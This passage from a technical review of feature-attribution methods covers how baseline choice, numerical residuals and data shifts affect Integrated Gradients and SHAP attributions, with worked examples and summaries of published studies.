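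A part of the line with almost no effect on the total can therefore largely determine how the total is divided among features. This happened in all three classifiers that Miglani and colleagues tested, where the full IG attributions resembled those from the flat stretch more than those from the rise. Attributions from the flat stretch were also worse at ranking pixels by how much the model relied on them. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) still lists noisy gradients from saturated regions as a weakness of path methods.

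### Wrong total, or wrong allocation of the right total

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, separates two ways in which a baseline can be wrong. The separation requires a choice of neutral prediction, f₀, such as the mean outcome. The question is then why the model outputs f(x) rather than f₀, so the right total is f(x) − f₀. If we average IG over baselines X' drawn from a reference distribution Q, the total is f(x) minus the mean output over Q. Subtracting the right total leaves

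$$\text{total error} = f_0 - \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim Q}[f(X')]$$

When Q contains only one input, the baseline x', the total error is f₀ − f(x'). This is the same identity as for a change of baseline, with f₀ as one of the two reference outputs. If the total error is zero, any errors in the individual attributions sum to zero, so they only shift credit between features.

Hentschel's worked example is the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean output is 2, which serves as f₀. The output at the average input (0, 0) is only 1. Hentschel's own choice of Q is the data restricted to inputs that the model maps to f₀. At the input (3, 1), where the output is 5, three choices of Q give:

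| Baselines | Attributions | Total | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| All the data | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Inputs with output 2 | (2.44, 0.56) | 3 | 0 |

Using the average input as the baseline explains the wrong difference. Averaging over all the data explains the right difference, but by Hentschel's standard it gives x₁ 0.44 too little and x₂ 0.44 too much. The wrong allocation is not necessarily the milder error, although Hentschel calls it quantitative and the wrong total qualitative. For an input with x₂ = 0.2, averaging over all the data gives x₂ an attribution of +0.2, while averaging over inputs with output 2 gives −0.24. A reader who wants to know whether x₂ helped or hurt would probably prefer a total that is off by 1 to an attribution with the wrong sign.

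Anyone who accepts f₀ can calculate the total error by running the model on the baselines, but an allocation error exists only relative to an allocation that someone has declared correct. When the total is wrong, the identity does not determine how much of each attribution's error comes from the total and how much from the allocation. In the example, with the average input as the baseline, the attribution to x₁ is 0.56 too high and the attribution to x₂ is 0.44 too high. These errors add up to the total error of 1, but there is no unique way to split each of them between the two sources.

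### Do two allocations of the same total conflict?

On one view, attributions from different baselines do not conflict, because they answer different questions. For example, Hentschel would explain why a bank rejected an application rather than accepting it by comparing it with accepted applications, and would explain a newborn girl's predicted adult height relative to other girls by comparing her with girls. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) makes the same case for Shapley values, arguing that the question should determine the reference distribution. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the choice depends on which axioms one prefers.

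Others treat the disagreement as a defect. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* argues that fixed baselines, such as a solid colour or a blurred image, introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that do not match the model's behaviour, making the attributions biased, fragile and open to manipulation. Sundararajan and Najmi complain that the many ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give such different results that the theorem identifying it as the only fair division loses its meaning.

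For the linear example, the first view is right. "Compared with x₂ = 0, this x₂ lowered the output" and "compared with x₂ = 2, it raised the output" are both true, and they contradict each other only if the reader ignores the baselines. This happens easily because a heatmap shows only the attributions, and few people who use a black baseline are trying to learn how their photograph differs from a black image.

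But the appeal to different questions is incomplete, because a question that names only a comparison output doesn't determine the attributions. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 2) both have output 3, so "Why 8 rather than 3?" fits both (6, −1) and (4, +1). The question must also specify a comparison input or population. Hentschel uses the data distribution, which is a further choice. Axioms can't determine the baseline, since IG satisfies the same axioms with either one. Even with a fully specified baseline, some attributions can still differ, such as (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) for the function that returns the smaller of two numbers.

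### Reading an attribution as local behaviour

Many users want to know how the output would change if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that they cannot safely infer from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a zero attribution that changing it would have no effect. Its theorems cover methods that, like IG and SHAP, are complete and treat non-interacting features separately, a property the paper calls linearity.

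In a model that depends on a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's attribution at f(x) − f(x'). Changing the model only away from x, so that f(x') takes a different value, can make the attribution any number without affecting the behaviour near x. Reversing the slope near x while keeping f(x) and f(x') the same leaves the attribution unchanged. The paper's general theorem is that, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour near x and that number as its attribution. It assumes that at least some baselines lie outside the neighbourhood of x and that the model class is rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet.

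The comparison with random guessing follows from this. Suppose a user wants to tell one local behaviour from another, say increasing from decreasing, using only the attribution. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed probability of flagging a model that is decreasing, and specificity the guaranteed probability of clearing one that is increasing. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

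Flagging 90% of models at random, without using the attribution, gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

These guarantees describe the worst case. To see whether typical models behave better, Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average over a family of very simple models that includes ax² − x. Suppose the baselines have mean 0 and mean square 3/4. At x = 1, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a/4 − 1. With a = 2, the slope is 3 but the attribution is −0.5. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the slope and the attribution have opposite signs about 31% of the time.

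Experiments on five tabular and three image datasets support this. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. For IG, a baseline with every feature at its minimum generally worked better than one with every feature at zero, but both were often near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

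The theorems concern what a user can conclude from an attribution, not whether the attribution is true. An attribution of −0.5 is still a correct account of the change from the baselines to the input. IG and SHAP satisfy both requirements, so the theorems do not show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, although Sarpong and Commey summarize them that way. In linear models, a user can read off the local behaviour exactly, and the plain gradient, which ignores the baseline, is reliable for small enough changes.

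Whether an explanation is informative seems to depend on how simple the model is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for sufficiently shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, but informative if its gradients and curvature are low.

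A method that gives up completeness or linearity falls outside the theorems, but it isn't necessarily reliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents such a method for language models. Its scores matter only relative to one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. For ten features and a model whose Lipschitz constant is 1, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

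## How to test sum stability and what the test shows

"Sum stability" is only a working term, so it has no standard test. Its definition suggests changing only the baseline and measuring how much the total changes.

1. Fix the model, the input and the output to explain, including the scale of that output.
2. List the baselines that someone could reasonably defend for the question at hand.
3. Compute the attributions from each baseline and add them up.
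4. Report the smallest total, the largest total and the range between them.
5. Run the model on each baseline and compare each total with f(x) − f(x').

If the method is complete, the totals vary exactly as much as the model's outputs at the baselines, so we can find the range without computing attributions. A team with three candidate baselines can find the range for every input by running the model three times, once on each baseline. The attributions are still worth computing, because step 5 can reveal a numerical error or a bug.

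Whether the sum looks stable can depend on the output scale. Suppose a classifier's raw score is 4 at the input, −3 at one baseline and −6 at another. The totals are 7 and 10, which looks unstable. As probabilities, the same three outputs are 0.982, 0.047 and 0.002, and the totals are 0.935 and 0.980, which looks fairly stable. Both scales are valid, but a range of totals is hard to interpret unless the scale is stated.

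Software can also display a prediction on a different scale from its attributions. To compare the two, DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the documentation of a commercial modelling platform, has the user add the base value, the attributions and any fixed offset, then apply the exponential or logistic function that produces the displayed prediction. Without this conversion, the sum will not match the displayed prediction even if the attributions are correct.

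The list of baselines matters just as much, and it should be published with the range so that readers can interpret the result. Adding a baseline can widen the range but never narrow it, so one absurd choice can make almost any model look unstable. In the linear example, the baseline (100, 0) gave a total of −195, while the three sensible baselines gave totals between 0 and 5.

Some image baselines are made from the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses three: a blurred copy of the input, the image with valid pixel values that is farthest from the input, and the input with random noise added. Each input has its own baseline, so the range has to be computed separately for each one.

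Random baselines add sampling error. Kavak and Wachinger, for example, average IG over 16 images of random noise. If the model's outputs on such images have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of 16 has a standard error of 0.2, so a difference of 0.1 between the mean outputs for two noise distributions could easily be due to chance.

Kavak and Wachinger also point out that recent methods based on image generators change the baseline and the path together. Either change could alter the allocation, so a comparison of allocations should keep the path rule fixed.

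Published comparisons of baselines often measure something other than sum stability. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve image baselines, including solid colours, noise and scrambled pixels, by scoring the quality of the resulting attributions. Such scores can't replace a comparison of the totals. Deletion and insertion scores, for instance, depend only on the order of the features (and on a baseline of their own, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows), so the total can change without affecting them.

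### Four baselines for a product

The model f = x₁x₂ is simple enough to work through by hand. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and IG gives the following results from four baselines:

| Baseline | Base value | Attributions | Total | Share of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.4 | (0.45, 0.15) | 0.6 | 75% |

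The totals run from 0.6 to 1, a range of 0.4, and the base values run from 0 to 0.4. The total and the allocation can change separately:

- **Only the allocation changes.** Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the total at 1, but the share of x₁ falls from 50% to nothing.
- **Only the total changes.** Moving from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers the total to 0.75, and the features still split it equally.
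- **Both change.** Moving from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.8) lowers the total to 0.6 and raises the share of x₁ to 75%.
- **Neither changes.** No two of the four baselines show this, but a fifth baseline, (−0.5, −0.5), gives the same attributions as (0.5, 0.5). For this model and input, the baselines (a, b) and (−b, −a) always give identical attributions.

When only the total changes, both attributions fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Someone who compared the raw numbers would conclude that each feature had become less important, although their shares are the same. This is a good reason to report the total and the shares separately.

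### What passing and failing mean

A wide range means the baselines are not interchangeable as reference points. This matters for any statement in output units or as a percentage of the score. In the table, x₂ contributes 0.5 relative to the first baseline and 0.15 relative to the last. Without the base values, a reader can't tell how much of that difference comes from the smaller change in output being explained.

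This doesn't mean the attribution method is faulty. Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present a baseline-dependent attribution as canonical. Otherwise, they call the dependence "the correct behaviour". That is right when the baselines represent different comparisons, such as an average applicant and an accepted one. But if two baselines are both supposed to represent an absence of information, and the model's outputs at them are far apart, at least one of those outputs is a poor stand-in for a neutral prediction.

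A narrow range doesn't show that the baselines give similar allocations, because any model with equal outputs at all the chosen baselines passes the test. The earlier model of contrast between two pixels outputs 0 on every solid colour, so it passes with black and white baselines even though they give opposite allocations. A classifier with a thousand classes may well give "goldfinch" a probability near zero on a black image, a grey image and random noise, and it would pass for that reason alone.

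The result also can't show whether the baselines are realistic, since all of them may be off-distribution inputs for which the model happens to give the same output. Anyone who selects baselines with equal outputs guarantees a pass before computing any attributions.

### Real changes and numerical ones

The comparison in step 5 gives the completeness residual, which is the computed total minus (f(x) − f(x')). If the base value changes and the residuals are negligible, the total changes because the base value did. If the total changes while the base value stays the same, the change comes from the residuals.

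With IG, residuals usually come from replacing the integral with a finite number of steps. For the product model with baseline (0, 0), 10 equal steps and the gradient taken at the start of each step, each feature's gradients run from 0 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1. They average 0.45 instead of the correct 0.5, so the total is 0.9, with a residual of −0.1. The same calculation from baseline (1, 0) is exact and gives a total of 1. The computed totals therefore differ by 0.1, even though the true totals are equal.

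With K steps, the residual from (0, 0) is −1/K, so doubling K halves it. Taking each gradient at the middle of its step removes the residual in this model, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the line.

Real networks need more steps. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used the gradient at the start of each step, along paths learned by an image-generating model. On small photographs of birds, the relative error in the total was 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200. At 50 steps, the average residual was 0.41 in units of the classifier's score, so a difference of 0.3 between the totals from two baselines would be hard to distinguish from numerical error.

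A test of sum stability should compare the residuals with the range of the totals. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing the residual with the size of the model's output and adding steps if the residual is large, which is sensible for checking one explanation. But if residuals can be as large as 0.4, the computed range can be wrong by up to 0.8, even if the output is 40 and each residual is at most 1% of it.

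Captum, Meta's open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, calls the residual the convergence delta. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page lists defaults of 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre method, which chooses points and weights to integrate smooth functions accurately. The function returns the residual only if the user asks for it. Captum also uses a baseline of zero unless the user supplies one, so some users will have used a zero baseline without knowing it. In the example on Captum's front page, the residuals are below 0.000001, which is rounding error, but the model is a toy with three inputs.

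Individual attributions can be wrong even when the residual is zero, because their errors can cancel. For the model x₁² − x₂², at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the correct attributions are (1, −1). The same 10-step calculation gives (0.9, −0.9). The total is correct at 0, but each attribution is 10% too small in magnitude. Repeating the calculation with many more steps would reveal the error. Sarpong and Commey recommend this kind of comparison, with a run that uses more computation, before concluding that two methods truly disagree.

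Some residuals do not depend on the number of steps. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that DeepLIFT, which is supposed to be complete, is not complete in networks that multiply features together. Their example is the product of ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), with baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 4. If we use DeepLIFT's rule for the ReLUs and ordinary gradients for the multiplication, each feature gets an attribution of 4, so the total is 8.

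SHAP software has a similar check, called additivity, which tests whether the base value plus the attributions equals the output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) left this check on while explaining small classifiers that detect sentiment from the internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. They treated any failure as a bug rather than numerical noise. SHAP and IG should agree exactly for their linear classifier, which gave them a second check on the code.

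Passing such a check shows that the sums are right for a given reference, so two methods can both pass with different totals. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured SHAP values from the average output over 100 background examples, and IG from the output at the average of those examples. The two outputs are equal for the linear classifier but generally differ for their small neural network.

### Measuring changes in the allocation

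Suppose that two baselines give four features the attributions (6, 3, 2, −1) and (5, 4, −1, 2). Both totals are 10, so a test of sum stability finds nothing. Four common measures compare the allocations:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | Share of features whose attributions have the same sign | 50% |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order | 0.8 |
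| Overlap of top features | Share of the top k features that the two rankings have in common | 100% for k = 2, 67% for k = 3 |
| Distance between normalized attributions | Divide each list by the sum of its absolute values, then add up the absolute differences (0 to 2) | 0.67 |

The two baselines would give a doctor the same two main reasons for a prediction but opposite answers about whether the third feature raised or lowered the risk. The measure should therefore match how the explanation will be used. Reporting only one measure makes it easy to choose whichever gives the better result.

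Each measure has a weakness. Sign agreement treats a switch from 0.001 to −0.001 like a switch from 5 to −5. In an image with tens of thousands of pixels, the order of the many near-zero attributions can dominate the rank correlation. The top-k overlap depends on the choice of k. To extend sign agreement to more than two baselines, one can calculate, for each feature, the share of baselines that give the majority sign, as Xie and Al-Moubayed do across examples.

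Normalizing by the sum of absolute values avoids dividing by a total near zero, but it discards the attributions' overall size. For example, (100, −100) and (1, −1) both sum to zero, and the distance between them after normalization is also zero. Reporting the sum of absolute values as well shows the difference in size.

These measures show agreement, not accuracy. For Xie and Al-Moubayed's neural network, the feature rankings from SHAP, IG and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. When the researchers changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its output, the effect sizes correlated with the three rankings at only about 0.2 to 0.28. Attributions that agree across baselines could likewise be inaccurate.

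### Checking sums over parts of the input

Completeness checks a single sum, over all the features. Ancona and colleagues extended the idea to smaller sets with a property they called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features, the attributions in S sum to the drop in output when those features return to their baseline values:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus S};\, x'_S), \qquad |S| = n$$

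If n is the total number of features, the test checks completeness. If n is 1, it requires each attribution to match the effect of removing that feature alone. In the product model with baseline (0, 0), IG passes for n = 2. It fails for n = 1 because removing either feature lowers the output by 1, but each attribution is only 0.5.

Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied, including IG and DeepLIFT, can satisfy the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact. They then measured how close each method comes. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and calculated the correlation between the sum of the attributions and the drop in output when those features were removed, then averaged over a thousand inputs. Removing one feature at a time worked best for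 small sets but became steadily worse as the sets grew, while IG and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many features.

The correlation gives no information about the total, because for a fixed n it stays the same if you double every attribution or add the same number to each. Sensitivity-n also can't be used to choose a baseline. For the product model with baseline (1, 0), IG's attributions are (0, 1). These satisfy sensitivity-n for every n, but only because x₁ never changes and the model is linear in x₂ alone. A baseline identical to the input would also pass, with every attribution equal to zero.

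Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (*Soft Local Completeness*, 2025) make a more basic criticism of the single sum. Multiplying any set of attributions by the right constant makes it complete, as long as its sum isn't zero. Even a map that gives every pixel the same number can be made complete this way. So a small residual isn't evidence of quality if someone has rescaled the attributions to produce it. Haddad and colleagues add that several well-regarded methods are not complete, and conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

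Their alternative is to cover random patches of the image with the baseline, which is black in their main experiments, and run the model on what remains visible. The completeness gap is how much the output rises above its value for the all-black image, minus the sum of the attributions for the visible pixels. For a photograph of an owl, the output rose by 0.8 for the full image and for three versions with different parts covered. Only a central strip containing the owl was visible in all four, and assigning the whole 0.8 to that strip leaves no gap in any of them.

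In the product model with baseline (1, 0), the flat attributions (0.5, 0.5) are complete but still have gaps. Restoring x₁ alone doesn't change the output, and restoring x₂ alone raises it by 1, so each attribution has a gap of 0.5. IG's attributions, (0, 1), have no gaps.

Usually no set of attributions can reduce every gap to zero, so Haddad and colleagues' method, SLOC, adjusts the map over 500 rounds to shrink the squared gaps, while penalizing rough or scattered maps. SLOC had the best combined deletion and insertion scores for two image classifiers, but another method outlined the objects better.

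SLOC does not guarantee completeness, so its total can change even when the base value doesn't. With baseline (0, 0), restoring either feature of the product alone leaves the output unchanged, and restoring both raises it by 1. Minimizing SLOC's loss over these three cases, without the penalties, gives attributions of (0.25, 0.25) and a total of 0.5. With baseline (1, 0), the same calculation gives (0, 1) and a total of 1. Haddad and colleagues report that other baselines gave the same trends in their experiments, but those trends concern how the methods compared, not whether the totals stayed the same.

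### Other meanings of stability

Most research on "stable" attributions keeps the baseline fixed and changes something else. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) studies small changes to the input or the model. It shows that if a model has Lipschitz constant L, replacing any set of features with baseline values leaves a function of the remaining features whose Lipschitz constant is at most L. It uses this result to bound how much Shapley values and similar attributions can change between nearby inputs. An explanation can be stable in this sense with each of two baselines and still differ greatly between them.

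Random sampling is another source of variation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input and measured how much the features' attribution distributions overlapped. They call a method k-stable if the distributions for its top k features are far enough apart for the order of those features to be reliable. On two of four tabular datasets, SHAP gave practically identical values in every run. Those runs all used the same background data, so they don't show how a different reference distribution would affect the values.

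Zhang and colleagues also compared random seeds, but for the model that supplied their paths. Retraining that model on its own output raised the rank correlation of attributions across seeds from 0.66 to 0.88.

In a fourth usage, stability means that the prediction stays the same. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a set of selected features, with everything else masked, and calls it stable if revealing a few more features leaves the prediction unchanged. In one example, the selected parts of a photograph were enough for the classifier to recognize a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more parts changed the answer to "coral reef". Jin and colleagues estimate how often the prediction changes by revealing random features, and about 150 samples are enough to get within 10 percentage points of the true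 rate with 90% confidence. The attributions are used only to select the features, so the test does not use their sum.

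## What happens when the input data are shifted

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data encode each feature. If black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels the value 1, the zero vector is a black image. If an engineer subtracts 1 from every pixel before training, black becomes −1 and white becomes 0, so the zero vector is now a white image.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add the same constant to every input, adjust the network so that all its predictions stay the same, and compare the explanations before and after. They call a method input invariant if its explanations respond to a transformation of the data only as much as the model does. Since the predictions don't change in this test, an input invariant method's explanations shouldn't change either.

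### The test and its results

A neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. If every input x becomes x + m, replacing the bias b with b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b$$

Every first-layer neuron then outputs the same value as before, and so does the rest of the network.

Kindermans and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and read pixels as numbers from 0 to 1. They shifted every pixel by −1 and made a second network by changing only the first-layer biases. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The attribution methods gave these results:

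| Method | Reference point | Same explanation from both networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | None stated | No |
| IG | Zero vector | No |
| IG | Black image | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Zero vector | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Learned from the data (PatternAttribution) | Yes |

Plain gradients also passed. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with the method it was averaging.

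IG passed the test with the black image as its baseline because Kindermans and colleagues defined "black" as the smallest pixel value in the dataset. That value moved from 0 to −1 with the data, so the difference between input and baseline stayed the same. The zero vector did not move, and in the shifted data zero is white. With the zero baseline, IG therefore compared each digit with a black image in the original network and a white image in the shifted one. The black-pixel problem then applies to white pixels in the shifted network, so the fully white parts of a digit could receive attributions from the original network but none from the shifted one.

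### A zero baseline becomes −m

Let f be the original model and g the shifted one, so that g(z) = f(z − m). Write IGᵢ(x, x', f) for the attribution of feature i at input x from baseline x'. For the shifted model, the input is x + m and the baseline is still 0:

- The distance feature i travels is xᵢ + mᵢ, which equals xᵢ − (−mᵢ).
- The gradient of g at a point on the line, α(x + m), is the gradient of f at α(x + m) − m. As α goes from 0 to 1, that point moves in a straight line from −m to x.

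Both parts of the IG formula are therefore those of the original model with baseline −m:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x + m,\, 0,\, g) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\, -m,\, f)$$

The same holds for the baseline Shapley value, since setting feature i to 0 in the shifted model is equivalent to setting it to −mᵢ in the original. The sum of the attributions changes by f(0) − f(−m), by the identity for a change of baseline.

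In the linear example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, a shift of (1, 1) turns the input (3, 1) into (4, 2). The adjusted model, g(z₁, z₂) = 2z₁ − z₂ + 2, still predicts 8.

| Model | Input | Baseline | Base value | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | 3 | (6, −1) | 5 |
| Shifted | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | (8, −2) | 6 |
| Shifted | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | (6, −1) | 5 |

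With the baseline left at zero, both attributions and the total change. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) restores all three.

A shift can also change individual attributions without changing their total. Many engineers subtract each feature's mean before training. If the means are (1, 2), a zero baseline in the centred data corresponds to the baseline (1, 2) in the earlier example, so centring the data reverses the sign of the second attribution.

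Kindermans and colleagues describe the two networks as having an identical f(x), which is true only if each network receives its own version of the data. On the same input, (3, 1), the original linear model outputs 8 and the shifted one outputs 7, so they compute different functions. The result therefore doesn't violate implementation invariance, the rule that networks computing the same function must receive the same attributions.

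### Shifts that draw a picture

The black baseline passed only because every pixel shifted by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues instead added a picture of a checkered box to every digit, IG failed with both baselines, and the checkered pattern appeared in the attributions. Their black baseline sets every pixel to the same minimum value, but the added picture shifted different pixels by different amounts. A baseline that used each pixel's own minimum over the dataset would have shifted by exactly m, as the data did, and passed.

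They also worked backwards from a picture they wanted to see. To make gradient × input produce a chosen explanation s for one input x, they set

$$m_i = \frac{s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i} - x_i$$

Multiplying the gradient by the shifted input x + m then gives s. They chose a hand-drawn cat for s and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanation of the digit for gradient × input and for IG with either baseline.

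The linear example needs no such limit. For IG from a zero baseline to give both features an attribution of 10, the formula requires m = (2, −11). The shifted input is then (5, −10), and the prediction is still 8. The base value is −12, which should look suspicious to anyone who sees it.

Manipulating attributions this way requires control of both the data preparation and the network's biases, so it is a risk mainly when the supplier of a model also supplies its explanations. Kindermans and colleagues worry most about audio and language models, where nobody would notice a planted pattern the way they would notice a cat in an image. One defence is to convert the baseline back to the original units. In the linear example, the converted baseline is (−2, 11), and the supplier would have to justify comparing inputs with that point.

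### Deep Taylor decomposition and its root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus the gradient there times the distance. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) turns this into an attribution method by applying the expansion layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The nearby point, called the root point, should give an output of zero. An example is the input photograph with the object blurred out. The root point serves as a baseline, and the user has to choose it.

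With a root point of zero, the method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. In Kindermans and colleagues' version, input i of a neuron receives the share wᵢxᵢ / Σⱼwⱼxⱼ of the neuron's score. If we treat the linear example as one neuron with a score of 8, the shares are 6/5 and −1/5, and the attributions are (9.6, −1.6). After the shift of (1, 1), the shares are 8/6 and −2/6, and the attributions are about (10.7, −2.7). This rule fails the test because the attributions change, even though they sum to 8 both times.

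PatternAttribution instead derives the root point from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output. Adding a constant to the data doesn't change a covariance, which is why Kindermans and colleagues call the method input invariant by construction. The argument is exact for a linear neuron. But in their formula for a neuron followed by a ReLU, one average of the neuron's output covers all cases, while the other averages cover only cases where that output is positive, so a shift doesn't cancel unless the output is always positive. The two heatmaps they published do match, so the problem may be only in how they wrote the formula.

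A later result makes passing the test less impressive. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove that the method reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly. If the root points may vary with the input, as they do in PatternAttribution, one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable root points. A useless method that returned the same picture for every input would also pass the test.

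### Moving the baseline with the data

The standard reply to the test is older than the test. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, ask how to divide a change in a quantity among its causes, for example how much of a rise in a firm's foreign purchasing bill comes from the amount bought, the price and the exchange rate. One of their axioms, affine scale invariance, requires that neither the units of a variable nor its zero point affect the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write it as

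$$A(x,\, x',\, f) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, f\circ T^{-1}\big)$$

Here A is the attribution method, and T replaces one feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero. The model f∘T⁻¹ converts the feature back to its old scale before making the prediction. The baseline x' undergoes the same conversion as the input, becoming T(x'). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that two earlier papers, including the one that introduced IG, print T where T⁻¹ should be. That version would apply the conversion twice instead of undoing it.

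IG satisfies the axiom because d cancels in the difference between input and baseline, and c cancels because it multiplies that difference and divides the gradient. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the axiom holds for a family of methods that includes IG and the baseline Shapley value, which they call by their older names, Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik. Applying the axiom to one feature at a time covers a shift by any vector m, including a constant or an image of a checkered box or a cat.

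Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the axiom with temperature. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, with a baseline of 0 °C, temperature gets an attribution of 40. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68 and the same baseline is 32, and the attribution is again 40. If the software keeps using zero, the baseline becomes 0 °F, or about −18 °C, and the attribution jumps to about 76. (A plain gradient has the opposite weakness: it ignores the zero point, but changing the units would reduce it from 2 to about 1.1.)

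Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also show that, among methods that follow one path on which no feature reverses direction, IG is the only one that satisfies the axiom of affine scale invariance and treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and colleagues add that IG averaged over a distribution of baselines satisfies the axiom too. If those baselines come from the training data, shifting the data also shifts the baselines.

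The axiom covers only changes of units and zero point, and IG's attributions can change under other transformations even if the baseline is converted in the same way. For example, for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1/2, 1/2). If the second feature is recorded as its square, u = x₂², the model becomes x₁√u. The input and baseline are still (1, 1) and (0, 0), but IG now gives (2/3, 1/3), because it integrates along a straight line, and a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones. The baseline Shapley value remains (1/2, 1/2), since it uses only the baseline and input values of each feature. The attributions sum to 1 in every case. If the test had used a squared or logarithmic scale, it could have exposed a real dependence of IG on how the data are recorded.

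### A fault of the method or of the zero baseline?

The IG attributions (8, −2) correctly account for the difference between the input (3, 1) and (−1, −1), the point in the original data that corresponds to the zero baseline after the shift. They are wrong only if the input is compared with (0, 0), as it was earlier. Kindermans and colleagues say that the methods that fail "incorrectly attribute", which is too strong for IG. Their paper concludes that whether IG passes depends on the reference point and the shift.

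The criticism is fairer to gradient × input, because its zero baseline is built in and the user cannot convert it.

The test is a convincing criticism of using zero by default. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use the all-zeros vector as the baseline, as Captum does by default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the same problem in a linear model that uses a person's gender. Being male has an attribution of 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under another, because zero stands for a different gender in each. Using the mean as the baseline gives the same attribution under both codings.

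Kindermans and colleagues also suggest normalizing the data to cancel the shift before computing attributions. Subtracting the mean would cancel any constant shift, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Zero would then always represent the average input. They consider normalization far from a systematic solution, since other transformations would need other corrections.

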